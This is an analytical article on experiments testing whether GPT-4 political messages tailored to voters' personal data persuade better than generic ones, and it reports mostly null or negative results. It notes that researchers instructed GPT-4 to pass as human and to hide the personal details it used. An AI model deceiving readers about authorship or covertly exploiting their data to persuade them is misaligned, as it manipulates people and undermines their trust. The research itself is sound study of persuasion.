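# Political microtargeting trials: messages tailored by language models against generic messages

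## What the trials compare

Political microtargeting means using data about a person or small group to choose or write a political message for them. In an example from the website openresearch.amsterdam, a party shows a nurse an advertisement about healthcare and a teacher one about education. Campaigns have long done something similar with polls and canvassers, but they now use more personal data to choose the message.

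Much of the public worry about political microtargeting goes back to Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that sold voter profiling to US campaigns. According to the FTC, the US consumer regulator, the company wanted Facebook profiles because research suggested they could predict personality. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2020) traced an app that had collected data on up to 87 million Facebook users. It found personality predictions for about 30 million US voters, but the methods were mostly off-the-shelf and some staff doubted their accuracy. The ICO could not determine which campaign work, if any, had used the Facebook data.

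Language models revived the worry because they make the writing almost free. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) explain in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that customised messages used to require a person to identify the relevant traits and then write or pick a text for each reader. A model can write a new text for every voter on a list. In *Does political microtargeting with large language models offer persuasive returns?*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) imagine very different messages for a 28-year-old non-religious liberal woman with a degree and a 61-year-old religious conservative man who stopped at high school.

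BMZ (2024), the German development ministry, notes that "microtargeting" has no widely accepted definition, and describes it as messages that campaigns both place strategically and tailor. Campaigns place a message by choosing whom to contact and tailor it by choosing what to say. They can do much of this placing with a single message. The ICO reports that AggregateIQ, a Canadian firm that bought Facebook advertising for several campaigns, sorted voters by how persuadable they seemed and aimed advertisements accordingly. Druckman (2023), in *Persuasive Political Targeting*, leaves this kind of audience selection out of the definition because nearly all campaigning would otherwise count as targeted.

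The language-model trials compare the effects of different messages. Researchers recruit the readers and give a message to everyone in the message groups, so the trials don't test the choice of whom to contact. If personal data help campaigns mainly by letting them decide whom not to contact, these trials cannot detect the benefit.

### A typical trial

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) describes one such trial. Participants joined through an online survey panel and gave their age, ethnicity, gender, education, religion, occupation, location, party, ideology and level of political engagement. Software then assigned each participant at random to one of four groups and drew one of four policy stances, on subjects such as NATO or digital privacy.

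Ten per cent of participants go straight to the final questions without reading a message. Another 16 per cent read a persuasive message that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest public model, writes without access to their profile. For 64 per cent, the software adds between one and nine of the participant's own answers to the model's instructions, and for the last 10 per cent it adds answers that are not the participant's own. Each message is about 200 words long. After reading it, participants answer five questions about their support for the stance.

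All participants fill in the profile, including those whose message does not use it. Answering questions about party and religion therefore cannot explain a difference between the groups, and random assignment makes the groups alike, on average, in everything else.

The instructions for tailored and generic messages differ by slightly more than the profile. For tailored messages, Hackenburg and Margetts told GPT-4 that it specialised in microtargeting and must not mention the personal details it was using. For generic messages, they told it that it was a persuasion expert writing for "a person". Argyle and colleagues similarly changed the role from an expert who writes for the public to one who writes for specific people. These trials therefore estimate the effect of the whole tailoring instruction, including the profile. That effect is probably close to the effect of the profile alone, but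 not identical.

### The advantage of tailoring

Let T be the mean agreement among people who read a tailored message, G the mean among people who read a generic one, and N the mean among people who read nothing. The effect of the tailored message is T − N and the effect of the generic message is G − N. The advantage of tailoring is the difference between these effects:

Advantage of tailoring = (T − N) − (G − N) = T − G

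A trial can estimate the advantage of tailored messages over generic ones without a no-message group, because that group's result cancels out when one message's effect is subtracted from the other's. Without that group, though, researchers can't tell whether either message persuaded anybody.

A tailored message can work well and still have no advantage over a generic one, as the example below shows with invented numbers. Agreement is measured from 0 to 100, and one percentage point (pp) is one point on that scale.

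| What the group read | Mean agreement | Effect against no message |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | |
| Generic message | 56 | +6 pp |
| Tailored message | 55 | +5 pp |
| Falsely tailored message | 53 | +3 pp |

Suppose support for a campaign's position is 50% among voters who see no message, 55% among those who see a tailored message and 56% among those who see a generic one. The advantage of tailoring is then 55 − 56 = −1 pp, so the campaign would have done slightly better without using voters' personal data. A newspaper could still truthfully report that messages written from that data moved opinion by 5 pp. Hackenburg and Margetts also estimated a larger effect for generic messages (6.20 pp) than for tailored ones (4.83 pp), but they could not distinguish the difference from zero.

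### The comparison messages

Researchers measure different effects depending on which comparison they choose, and this explains much of the apparent disagreement in the literature.

Researchers use a no-message group to learn whether a message persuades at all, because some people already agree with it. Noels, Rogiers and colleagues' survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, which covers studies released up to October 2025, cites a propaganda experiment in which roughly 24 per cent of people who saw no article agreed with its thesis, against 47 per cent of those who read a human-written one. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), the control group instead talked to a model about neutral topics such as recycling or artificial sweeteners, which accounts for any effect of simply talking to a machine.

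A generic message is what the formula above requires, and here the vocabulary is treacherous, because "generic" has two meanings.

In most language-model trials, the generic message is newly written for each respondent. Argyle and colleagues had GPT-4 write it without any information about the respondent, so two people in the same group read slightly different words. The group's mean therefore reflects the average quality of the model's drafts. Hackenburg and Margetts did the same but called the condition "best message", which could mislead readers because nobody had tested a set of messages and chosen the most effective one.

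MIT News' *Study* describes an experiment by Ben Tappin, David Rand and colleagues that compared targeted video advertisements with the best single one from a pretest. No language model wrote the advertisements. In the pretest, more than 23,000 people watched one of many advertisements or saw only basic information about the policy. Over 5,000 others were then split between a control group and three kinds of advertisement: the overall winner of the pretest, one drawn at random, or one that a statistical model picked to suit the viewer's characteristics. Druckman reports results for the part of the study where targeting did well. The targeted advertisements were about 70 per cent more persuasive than the pretest winner and about 200 per cent more persuasive than an arbitrary one. These figures imply that the pretest winner was itself about three quarters more persuasive than an arbitrary advertisement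 (3 ÷ 1.7 ≈ 1.76).

A pretested generic message can also outperform tailored ones. Sorace, Robinson and colleagues (2025), in *Nano-targeting or mass appeal, what makes persuasive climate communications?*, asked British respondents to choose between climate messages with randomly varied parts, then combined the most popular parts into one message for everyone. That message raised support for net zero policies from 42 to 52 per cent and outperformed messages tailored to individuals by a clear margin.

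The single best message is usually the harder comparison, and the more relevant one for a campaign with money for pretests. Comparing against a fresh message answers a narrower question, whether a profile helps a model to write. A tailored message that only ties with a fresh generic message would probably lose to a pretested one, though it is less clear by how much. Noels and colleagues describe a trial in which participants picked the most persuasive of several AI drafts for others to read, and the picks did not do significantly better than unselected drafts. However, picking by eye is a weaker method than measuring which draft changes minds.

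A falsely tailored message isolates accuracy. The model goes through the same exercise of writing for a particular person, only it is the wrong person. If F is mean agreement after such a message, the advantage of tailoring splits into two pieces:

T − G = (T − F) + (F − G)

In the invented trial, T − G = (T − F) + (F − G) becomes −1 = 2 + (−3). Messages tailored with correct information (T) beat messages tailored with wrong information (F) by 2 percentage points but lost to the generic message (G) by 1 point. Anyone who looked only at T − F would conclude that microtargeting works. F − G doesn't measure only the harm done by tailoring, because a text meant for someone else may itself put the reader off.

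That possibility matters more for personality studies, where researchers may compare an advertisement that fits the reader, say an extravert, with one written for the opposite personality. The difference between them combines the gain from a good fit with the harm from a bad one, which no campaign would cause on purpose. That harm can be large. Sorace and colleagues found that support fell more among people who saw messages they were predicted to dislike than it rose among people who saw messages they were predicted to like. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, a set of studies on personality and political advertisements, uses the degree of mismatch between advertisement and reader as its predictor. It estimates that moving from the median mismatch to none would win over 2,490 people in 100,000. Extrapolating from the same data, it estimates that moving from the worst match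 to the best would win over 11,405, more than four times as many.

Some trials compare a model with a human opponent. Noels and colleagues summarise live debates in which GPT-4 persuaded about as well as a human debater, and better than one when it had basic facts about the person it was debating. Such results are relevant to whether a model can replace a human persuader. Measuring the advantage of tailoring requires comparing the model that has those facts with the same model without them.

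### What the researchers measure

Most of the relevant trials measure attitudes. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), participants answered three questions on a 0–100 scale before and after encountering the model's arguments. Hackenburg and Margetts asked only afterwards. Random assignment makes that legitimate, but also measuring attitudes beforehand removes much of the noise caused by differences in people's initial views. It also lets researchers choose which side to argue. Argyle and colleagues used it to send counter-attitudinal messages, which argue against the reader's existing position. Hackenburg and Margetts chose the stance at random, so their messages sometimes argued for a position the reader already held. On renewable energy, where support was very high from the start, none of their messages had a detectable effect.

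An average shift of 5 percentage points (pp) on an attitude scale measures how far attitudes moved, not how many people changed theirs. It could mean that everyone moved five points, or that one reader in ten moved fifty. Trials also use different scales, which must be converted before their results can be compared. Argyle and colleagues report shifts of 0.05 to 0.08 on a measure where a respondent could move at most 2 points, which is equivalent to 2.5 to 4 pp. The rise from 42 to 52 per cent in the British climate study is a change in the share of supporters, so it is not directly comparable with these shifts.

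Perceived persuasiveness is the reader's rating of how convincing a message is, which *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* records on a five-point scale. It does not measure whether the reader's own opinion changed. High ratings and opinion change often go together, but *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* warns that a better opinion of a message does not necessarily bring a change of attitude. Hackenburg and Margetts collected something close to both measures. Readers of tailored messages were 4.3 pp more likely than readers of generic ones to say that the text would appeal most to someone somewhat similar to themselves, but the tailoring did not make them agree more.

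Ratings are practical because one person can rate several messages. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, a series of personality studies, includes designs in which the same people respond to more than one version. Attitudes are harder to measure this way, since the first message may already have moved the reader before the second. But a reader who rates a matched and an unmatched text side by side may also notice a contrast that a voter who sees one advertisement would not.

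Vote intention is closer to what campaigns want. Argyle and colleagues asked respondents how willing they were to vote for a candidate who shared the message's position, and they call such answers an imperfect proxy for behaviour. They also cite earlier microtargeting research by Tom Dobber and others in which results differed between candidate support, party support, vote intention and actual votes. An advantage on one of these measures doesn't establish an advantage on the others.

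Trials measure actual behaviour less often than any other outcome. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* records whether people signed real British petitions and whether they donated money, and it measures attitudes separately. It compares persuasive conversations with neutral ones, so it tests persuasion in general rather than tailoring. Noels and colleagues note that in the personality studies, which did compare matched with unmatched messages, the effects on willingness to pay or donate were smaller and less consistent than the effects on perceived persuasiveness.

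## When tailoring can beat a single message

Tailoring has an advantage only if different messages work best on different people. If one message persuades everybody more than the alternatives, a campaign can send it to the whole electorate and needs no personal data. Hackenburg and Margetts describe microtargeting as relying on differences in response, or treatment effect heterogeneity, and add that much earlier research found such differences to be rare.

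### What a perfect match is worth

Suppose a campaign has several messages and knows how far each one would move each person. Write e(i, m) for the effect of message m on person i. The most that tailoring could add is then:

Largest possible advantage = average over people of [highest e(i, m) for that person] − highest average e(i, m) of any one message

The first term is the mean effect when everyone gets the message that works best on them. The second is the mean effect of the best single message. Here is an invented case with two groups of equal size:

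| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message A | 6 pp | 4 pp | 5 pp |
| Message B | 3 pp | 5 pp | 4 pp |
| Best message for each group | 6 pp (A) | 5 pp (B) | 5.5 pp |

Sending message A to everyone gains 5 pp, and perfect tailoring gains 5.5 pp. The 0.5 pp advantage comes entirely from group 2, whose members gain 1 pp more from B than from A.

Real campaigns sometimes pick the wrong message. If the campaign in this example picks the right one for a share q of each group, group 1 moves by 6q + 3(1 − q) pp and group 2 by 5q + 4(1 − q) pp, for an average of 3.5 + 2q pp. A campaign that is right 60% of the time gains 4.7 pp, less than the 5 pp it would gain by sending A to everybody. Tailoring does as well as sending A to everybody when the campaign is right 75% of the time, and better above that.

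That threshold assumes equal accuracy in both groups, but mistakes about group 1 lose more. Sending B to someone in group 1 loses 3 pp, while sending A to someone in group 2 loses 1 pp. A campaign that is always right about group 1 and right half the time about group 2 gains 5.25 pp. If the accuracies are swapped, it gains 4.75 pp, although it is still right about three people in four.

If message B instead moved group 1 by 3 pp and group 2 by 2 pp, people would still differ in their response, because each message would move group 1 further than group 2. But A would be more effective for everyone, so perfect tailoring would have no advantage over sending everyone A.

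Shchetkina and Berman (2024), in *When Is Heterogeneity Actionable for Personalization?*, use the term "crossover" for the kind of difference between people that makes tailoring useful, where one message works better than another for some people and worse for others. In their example, a shop texts its customers one of two offers. In one version, the offers bring in an average of 24.5 and 26.5 per customer, and matching offers to income raises the average to 26.9. In the other version, spending depends on income in the same way, but the averages are 19.5 and 31.5. The stronger offer then does better at almost every income, so matching adds nothing.

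In Shchetkina and Berman's model, the gain from tailoring depends on how much people vary in their response to the same message, how far apart the messages' average effects are, and how closely a person's response to one message tracks their response to another. They checked the model against two large field experiments, which tested 22 and 19 ways of encouraging people to get a flu vaccination. Matching people to messages improved on the best single message by 4 per cent in one experiment and 18 per cent in the other. They attribute the difference mainly to greater variation in response in the experiment with the larger gain, whose data included more relevant facts about the participants.

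In both experiments, though, a small reduction in the correlation between messages would have added more than a similar increase in that variation. So five versions of one argument are presumably a poor basis for tailoring a campaign's messages, since they will tend to move the same people.

### Evidence that people respond in parallel

Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) ran the largest test of whether political advertisements work differently on different people, reported in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*. In 29 separate weeks of the 2016 US presidential campaign, they showed samples of Americans either current campaign advertisements or one for car insurance. The 59 experiments tested 49 campaign advertisements on 34,000 participants.

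The average advertisement moved people's opinion of a candidate by 0.049 points on a scale from 1 to 5, or about 1.2 percentage points. It moved vote intention by 0.7 percentage points, which could have been due to chance. Democrats, Republicans and independents responded by similar amounts, and so did people inside and outside the battleground states. Coppock and colleagues concluded that campaigns should think carefully before paying for expensive targeting or tailoring.

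Their data are slightly more favourable to tailoring than that conclusion suggests. When they split each experiment by party and type of state, they estimated that true effects on candidate favourability had a standard deviation of 0.15 scale points. That is small on a five-point scale but three times the average effect. They also rejected the hypothesis that all these effects were equal (P = 0.0002). They could not reject it for vote intention, for which the *Errata on Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)* corrects the P value from 0.96 to 0.0961.

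A campaign could use only some of this variation. Part of it reflects advertisements that were better or worse for everybody. Another part is partisan. Democrats moved by about 2.7 pp after pro-Democratic advertisements and not detectably after pro-Republican ones, whereas Republicans responded about equally to both. A Democratic campaign might use that to decide whom to contact, but it wouldn't send Republicans a pro-Republican advertisement. Coppock and colleagues didn't measure personality, moral values or interest in politics, so their results don't rule out that people who differ in those traits respond best to different advertisements.

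Coppock's *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022) extends the claim from candidates to policy. It argues that people who start from very different positions change their minds by similar amounts when they receive the same information. The book draws on 23 randomised experiments, according to EGAP's profile of Coppock.

One of those experiments used a newspaper article in which the Republican senator Rand Paul argued for a flat income tax of 14.5 per cent. Coppock's 2019 draft of the book reports results for about 1,000 people from an online labour market and for a second sample of journalists, lawyers, political staff and other policy professionals. Democrats and Republicans started more than a point apart on a seven-point scale in the first sample and about two and a half points apart in the second. In both samples, both parties moved between half a point and a full point towards the flat tax.

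Coppock separates a strong and a weak form of the thesis. In the strong form, information has exactly the same effect on everyone. Coppock calls this trivially easy to refute, because a large enough experiment will distinguish an effect of 3 points among Democrats from one of 5 points among Republicans. In the weak form, a message that persuades one group doesn't push another group the opposite way.

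If the strong form were true, tailoring would be pointless, because the same message would work best for everyone. Under the weak form, tailoring can still help. In the invented case above, both messages move both groups in the intended direction, and tailoring still gains half a point. Small differences that Coppock considers politically unimportant are enough for a crossover, though the resulting advantage will usually be small too.

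The book also mostly sets aside group cues, which people use to infer what to think from who else holds a view. A tailored message can include these cues as well as information, so parallel responses to information don't show how people respond to a message in their own party's voice.

In *Machine learning reveals how personalized climate communication can both succeed and backfire*, Harinen, Filipowicz and colleagues (2021) reanalysed an earlier study of online advertisements about climate change. They found that the advertisements raised belief in climate change among some people and lowered it among others, depending on age and ethnicity. If that pattern is real, tailoring is worth much more than in the invented case, because it also avoids lowering some people's belief.

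But it is easy to find differences between subgroups by searching existing data. Coppock and colleagues point out that if journals had published only the statistically significant results among their 59 experiments, readers would have seen one large success and three failures. Theorists could then have attributed the contrast to the advertisements' content or timing, even though sampling noise was enough to produce it. Evidence of backfire would be much stronger if researchers predicted which groups would react badly and a new trial confirmed it.

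### Matching tested advertisements to people

Tailoring did best in an experiment that Tappin and colleagues ran on an online survey platform in 2022 and published in 2023 as *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting*. They used pretested video advertisements about two policies. According to Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm that summarised the paper, one set of messages supported President Biden's immigration reform and the other opposed a universal basic income.

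The pretest measured how much each advertisement moved opinion among people with different characteristics. The researchers trained a machine-learning model on those results. For each new participant in the targeted group, the model chose the advertisement it predicted would be most persuasive.

The 70 per cent advantage over the pretest winner comes from the part of the study in which every advertisement addressed the same policy, and it differed greatly between the two policies, immigration and basic income. Gilbert + Tobin report that the chosen advertisements on immigration were more than twice as persuasive as the best single one, so the advantage on basic income must have been well below 70 per cent.

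A gain of this size requires groups to respond very differently to the same message. With two messages and two equal groups, one message might have to move group 1 by roughly 6 pp and group 2 by 1 pp, while the other does the reverse. Either message alone would average 3.5 pp and perfect matching would achieve 6 pp, a gain of 71 per cent. Such differences are far from parallel persuasion, so the immigration result is evidence against Coppock's thesis, though it concerns one policy and one set of videos.

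The researchers also varied how many characteristics of each participant they gave the model, from one to four, including party, ideology, age and moral values. Using more than one brought no further gain, and Rand told MIT News that they "didn't find much evidence that microtargeting works". Rand was referring to targeting by several traits at once. Choosing messages by a single trait such as party worked well, but campaigns have always been able to do that without detailed personal profiles.

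The extra characteristics may not have helped because people's reactions differed mainly along one line, such as party. Or finer differences may have existed, but the pretest was too small to measure them. Even with 23,000 participants, few are left in each group after dividing them among two policies, many advertisements and every combination of age, party and ideology. The additional data might have been useful with a larger pretest.

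In a second study, the campaign could address different issues with different people, so the model chose both which of a person's attitudes to target and which video to use. Gilbert + Tobin describe the matched videos as slightly less effective than showing everyone the same pretested video. The matched videos still clearly outperformed untested videos. In this setting, pretesting helped, but matching added no detectable benefit.

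*Does Microtargeting Work?* (Jacobs-Harukawa, 2021) used a similar method on real advertisements against Joe Biden a few days before the 2020 election. The first 1,500 participants each saw one of five advertisements, picked at random. A model trained on their answers then chose advertisements for the next 900. Among unaligned people who hadn't yet voted, the chosen advertisements raised the share who disliked Biden by 8.7 percentage points and lowered the share intending to vote for him by 7.1 points, compared with random ones. There was no detectable difference among Democrats or Republicans.

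The comparison with random advertisements may overstate the benefit of tailoring in this result. A model can beat random choice by showing the strongest advertisement more often, which requires no personal data. Jacobs-Harukawa tried to separate this gain from the gain due to better matching of advertisements to voters, and attributed 98 per cent of the effect on these unaligned voters to matching. The model had indeed shown all five advertisements about equally often. However, nobody was assigned to see one best advertisement, so the experiment doesn't directly measure the advantage over a single message. Jacobs-Harukawa had also picked five advertisements that clearly addressed different audiences and had no obvious winner among them, which are the conditions where crossovers are most likely.

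### Choosing a message and writing one

In these experiments, software chose among finished advertisements using data on how each one had changed people's opinions. A language model that writes a tailored message has no such data, because nobody has read the message before. It has to predict from a short profile which argument will persuade the reader.

Even for a general audience, it is difficult to predict which advertisements will persuade, and common theories of advertising are of limited help, according to PoliSciData's summary of *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024). The paper analysed 146 experiments that US campaigns had run on 617 advertisements with more than 500,000 respondents. Predicting which of two arguments will work better on one particular reader is presumably harder still, because differences in effect between readers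 are usually smaller than the effects themselves.

One advantage of writing new messages is that the campaign isn't limited to those it already has. If none of its videos appeals to older religious voters, a model that chooses among them can only pick the least bad one, while a language model can produce something new. Adding messages can never lower the value of a perfect match, but it may also improve the best single message. Shchetkina and Berman find that more options sometimes reduce the advantage of matching.

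Choosing from tested messages requires a pretest with thousands of people. Campaigns rarely find out afterwards whether the matching worked, because they seldom have reliable information on how anyone's attitude or vote changed. Rand contrasts campaigns with a company selling products on Facebook, which learns who bought something and keeps adjusting its advertisements.

A campaign could combine the two methods by having a language model draft many messages, testing them on a large sample and matching the tested drafts to voters. Trials that compare untested tailored messages with untested generic ones can't show how well this would work. We also can't infer from Tappin and colleagues' 70 per cent figure what a language model can achieve with a voter's profile and no test results.

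### Whether tailoring can lose

Tailoring can do worse than a generic message, even though a campaign that tailors is free to send everyone the generic message if that is the best choice for them all.

The argument is correct for an ideal chooser. Each person's best message is by definition at least as good for that person as the message that does best on average. This still holds after averaging over everybody, so the first term of the formula can't be smaller than the second. The chooser only needs to know the true average response of every group it can distinguish, not each individual's response, and to pick the best message for each group.

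The argument fails when the chooser has to estimate those averages, because it will sometimes mistake noise for a crossover and move people from a better message to a worse one. Shchetkina and Berman cite several commercial examples. In Smith and colleagues (2023), machine-learning methods performed between 31 per cent worse and 15 per cent better than the best uniform policy, depending on the data available. In another case, giving every customer the shortest free trial worked better than using an algorithm to choose the length for each customer.

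In their British climate experiment, Sorace and colleagues used the same survey data to design one message for everyone and to train a model that assembled messages for individuals. Both approaches used the same kinds of pledges and framings. The tailored messages did worse than the single message overall and better only among people who already favoured climate action, possibly because the model had learned which messages people preferred rather than which ones changed their minds.

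Language models are even further from the ideal chooser. In Hackenburg and Margetts' trial, GPT-4's tailored messages did significantly worse than its generic ones on two of four issues. GPT-4 also had less freedom than the argument assumes, because its instructions told it to use the reader's attributes and didn't give it the option of sending a generic message instead.

A cautious campaign could tailor only when it is confident enough about a voter's group. In the invented case, suppose it believes with probability p that a voter belongs to group 2. Message A would then move the voter by 6 − 2p on average and message B by 3 + 2p, so B is the better choice only if p is above 75%. If the campaign's probabilities are accurate, following this rule will do at least as well on average as sending everyone message A. But the campaign will still send message A to most people unless its data are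 very informative, and it can't work out the threshold without first measuring both messages' effects.

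## Targeting by demographic and party data

A campaign's voter file mostly holds simple facts such as age, address and party. In a study published in the journal PNAS in June 2024, Hackenburg and Margetts tested whether GPT-4 could use such facts to write more persuasive messages without a pretest of which arguments work on whom. GPT-4 wrote the messages in July 2023 for US participants from Prolific, an online survey platform. The final dataset covers 8,587 participants.

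GPT-4 was the natural choice in 2023, but it is now an old model. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), it led the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, for about a year from March 2023. Models have improved a great deal since. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, GPT-3.5 scores 119, GPT-4 scores 122 or 126 depending on the version, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Researchers can't easily repeat the trial with the same model, because OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives shutdown dates in March and October 2026 for the two 2023 versions of GPT-4. OpenAI also plans to shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026.

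A model that scores higher on this index isn't necessarily better at tailoring. The benchmarks mostly test knowledge, reasoning and coding, while guessing what will persuade a particular stranger may be a different skill.

### The profiles and the instructions

The questionnaire covered ten attributes, seven demographic and three political (party, ideology and political engagement). Hackenburg and Margetts chose attributes that earlier microtargeting research had used and that campaigns can find in voter databases. Such databases often contain more, such as voting and donation history, which Hackenburg and Margetts mention in a Q&A published by their institute but did not include in the trial.

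For each participant in the tailored group, the software drew one of the numbers 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and picked that many of the participant's attributes at random. It listed them in the prompt as facts about "person X", the person GPT-4 had to persuade. The generic prompt left out both this list and the instruction to choose arguments, tone and style to suit the reader's attributes.

GPT-4's instructions barred it from mentioning the reader's details and, in every group, told it to pass as human. Hackenburg and Margetts reasoned that voters dislike microtargeting and distrust text written by AI, so concealing both should produce the strongest effect. The ban on mentioning details excluded open appeals, such as a message that addresses nurses as nurses. GPT-4 also couldn't choose the subject, because the software had already drawn the stance. The trial therefore did not test tailoring that sends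 nurses and teachers advertisements on different subjects.

Many of the profiles also contained little information. The average tailored message used five of the ten attributes. Because the software picked them at random, GPT-4 received the reader's party for only half of the tailored messages, and for about 31 per cent it received neither party nor ideology. One in five used a single attribute, which might be only the reader's gender. The average effect of tailored messages therefore combines results from sparse and nearly complete profiles.

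About 5,500 participants (64 per cent) received tailored messages, about 1,370 received generic messages, and about 860 each received falsely tailored messages or no message. The tailored group was presumably so large because it was also used to compare the five profile sizes. The uneven split made the main comparison, between tailored and generic messages, less precise. Splitting the same people equally between those two groups would have made the standard error of the difference (its typical error due to chance) about 20 per cent smaller.

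### Results by issue

The four stances concerned digital privacy, sanctions against China, support for NATO and renewable energy. The table shows how much each kind of message changed agreement, in percentage points, compared with no message. The P value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two kinds of message were equally persuasive.

| Issue | Tailored | Generic | Falsely tailored | Tailored minus generic | Tailored minus falsely tailored |
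|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 6.37 | 8.03 | +1.65 (P = 0.171) | −0.01 (P = 0.997) |
| China sanctions | 7.29 | 11.94 | 4.21 | −4.65 (P < 0.001) | +3.08 (P = 0.082) |
| NATO support | 5.62 | 8.37 | 0.96 | −2.75 (P < 0.042) | +4.66 (P < 0.001) |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.14 | −0.66 (P = 0.547) | +0.27 (P = 0.818) |
| All four, weighted | 4.83 | 6.20 | 3.12 | −1.37 (P = 0.226) | +1.71 (P = 0.152) |

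Generic messages did significantly better than tailored ones on China and NATO. On China, the effect of tailored messages was about 40 per cent smaller than that of the generic message. The gains of "up to 12 percentage points" that Hackenburg and Margetts report in their abstract refer to this result, so the most persuasive messages in the trial used no personal data.

The evidence on NATO is weaker than the evidence on China. When researchers make the same comparison on four issues, the chance that at least one result looks significant by luck is well above 5 per cent. A common correction for this would require a P value below 0.0125, which the China result meets and the NATO result does not.

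Tailored messages did better than generic ones only on digital privacy, and that difference could easily be due to chance. Even if it is real, accurate information about the reader doesn't seem to have caused it, because messages written for the wrong profile did just as well. Another part of the tailoring instructions might have helped on this issue, such as the request to choose arguments strategically for one individual.

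The privacy messages argued against strengthening privacy rights. Hackenburg and Margetts describe their effect as a nearly 50 per cent increase in support, which is consistent with a rise of 8 percentage points if support started at around 16 or 17 points out of 100.

Support for renewable energy, by contrast, was so high at the start that it had little room to rise. A trial can't show whether tailoring improves persuasion on an issue where no message changes people's views. In practice the comparison depends on three stances, where the tailored messages trailed the generic ones by an average of 1.9 percentage points.

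The accuracy of the profile clearly mattered only on NATO, where messages GPT-4 wrote for the right profile moved readers by 5.62 percentage points and messages it wrote for the wrong profile moved them by less than 1. The difference on China was in the same direction but could be due to chance. The generic message still did better than the targeted ones on both issues.

The advantage of tailoring was 6.3 percentage points larger on privacy than on China. Judging by the published P values, that gap is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be noise. The benefit of matching also depended heavily on the policy in the video experiments by Tappin and colleagues. But four stances, one per issue, are too few to show which kinds of issue favour tailoring.

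### The pooled result

Hackenburg and Margetts combined the issues using a precision-weighted mean, which gives more weight to issues with more precise estimates. On that measure, tailored messages did not differ significantly from generic ones. Falsely tailored messages did significantly worse than generic ones (P = 0.016) but not significantly worse than accurately tailored ones.

As in the invented trial, the advantage of tailoring has two parts. An accurate profile raised the result by 1.71 percentage points compared with a wrong one, but a wrong profile lowered it by 3.08 points compared with none. An accurate profile therefore did 1.37 points worse than no profile.

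The published P value of 0.226 looks high given the results for individual issues. Averaging the four issues' differences, weighted using the standard errors implied by their P values, gives a deficit of about 1.3 pp and a P value of about 0.04. Hackenburg and Margetts may have compared the two pooled effects as if they were independent, although both were measured against the same small no-message group. Noise in that group cancels out when tailored messages are compared directly with generic ones, so leaving it in overstates the uncertainty of the difference.

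This recalculation uses rounded figures and doesn't prove that tailoring does harm. It averages over these four stances, and the difference changes sign between them, so it is a poor guide to the effect on a fifth. The published pooled result is also compatible with a small true advantage for tailoring of just under 1 percentage point. But the trial is evidence against the idea that giving GPT-4 a voter's basic details makes its messages much more persuasive. In the University of Oxford's *Effectiveness of large language models in political microtargeting assessed in new study*, Margetts presents the finding as a challenge to technology executives' "grand claims" about microtargeting with language models. That seems fair for claims of a large gain from this kind of data.

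After the attitude questions, participants said who they thought had written the message. Readers of tailored messages were 3 pp more likely than readers of generic ones to think AI had written it (P = 0.012). Tailoring may have made the text sound slightly less natural, but this can't account for much of the deficit. Even if suspecting AI had eliminated the message's effect on those extra 3 per cent of readers, the average effect would have fallen by only about 0.2 pp.

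### More attributes and different attributes

Hackenburg and Margetts found no significant evidence that GPT-4's messages worked better when they used more attributes, as would be expected if too little personal data had limited the model. They estimated that each additional attribute added 0.13 percentage points (P = 0.20), or about 1 point from one attribute to nine. A direct comparison of messages that used one attribute with messages that used nine also found no significant difference (P = 0.805).

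The estimates for single issues don't form a clear pattern. Each attribute added 0.35 pp on privacy (P = 0.066), 0.37 pp on China (P = 0.105) and 0.06 pp on renewable energy (P = 0.738), but subtracted 0.27 pp on NATO (P = 0.205). The accuracy of the profile mattered most on NATO, so one would expect more information to help there if anywhere. The mixed signs are probably noise around a small or zero effect.

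The average tailored message used five attributes and had an effect of 4.83 pp. At 0.13 pp per attribute, using nine would raise that to about 5.35 pp, still below the 6.20 pp of generic messages. But the estimate is imprecise. Its P value implies a 95% confidence interval (the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data) of about −0.07 to 0.33 pp per attribute. At the top of that range, messages using nine attributes would roughly match generic ones. The results are therefore compatible with richer profiles helping somewhat, but not with a steep rise for each additional attribute.

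Hackenburg and Margetts preregistered a plan to include generic messages in this analysis as messages with zero attributes. They left these messages out because the generic prompt was worded slightly differently, and they report that the results hold either way. Leaving them out makes sense because a difference caused by the prompt's wording could otherwise look like an effect of the first few attributes.

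They also tested whether messages that used one attribute, such as party or religion, differed in effect from messages that used another. They found no significant differences overall (P = 0.689) or on any single issue, where P values ranged from 0.183 for China to 0.885 for privacy.

This is weaker evidence than it may seem. Most messages used several attributes, so the same message counts towards several estimates. Of the messages that used party, about 62 per cent also used religion, and the same holds for any other pair. That overlap makes a useful attribute hard to distinguish from a useless one. The cleanest comparison would involve only messages written from one attribute, but there were only about 110 of those per attribute, spread over four issues. (The paper's list of attributes for this test also has income where the questionnaire had occupation, presumably a slip.)

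Hackenburg and Margetts acknowledge that they did not test combinations of attributes. Age and gender together might be more informative than either alone, because an argument that suits young women may not suit young men or older women. But ten attributes make 45 possible pairs, and testing them all would probably produce some statistically significant results by chance.

The finding about party need not conflict with the gains that Tappin and colleagues got from a single trait, because their software had pretest results and GPT-4 had only the party label. Party may well predict which message works best on someone, even if a language model can't identify that message from the label alone.

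### Differences between readers

Hackenburg and Margetts found that the effect of tailoring differed significantly by age, but not by gender, education, party, political engagement or religion. Tailored messages persuaded people aged 46 or over more than they persuaded younger people.

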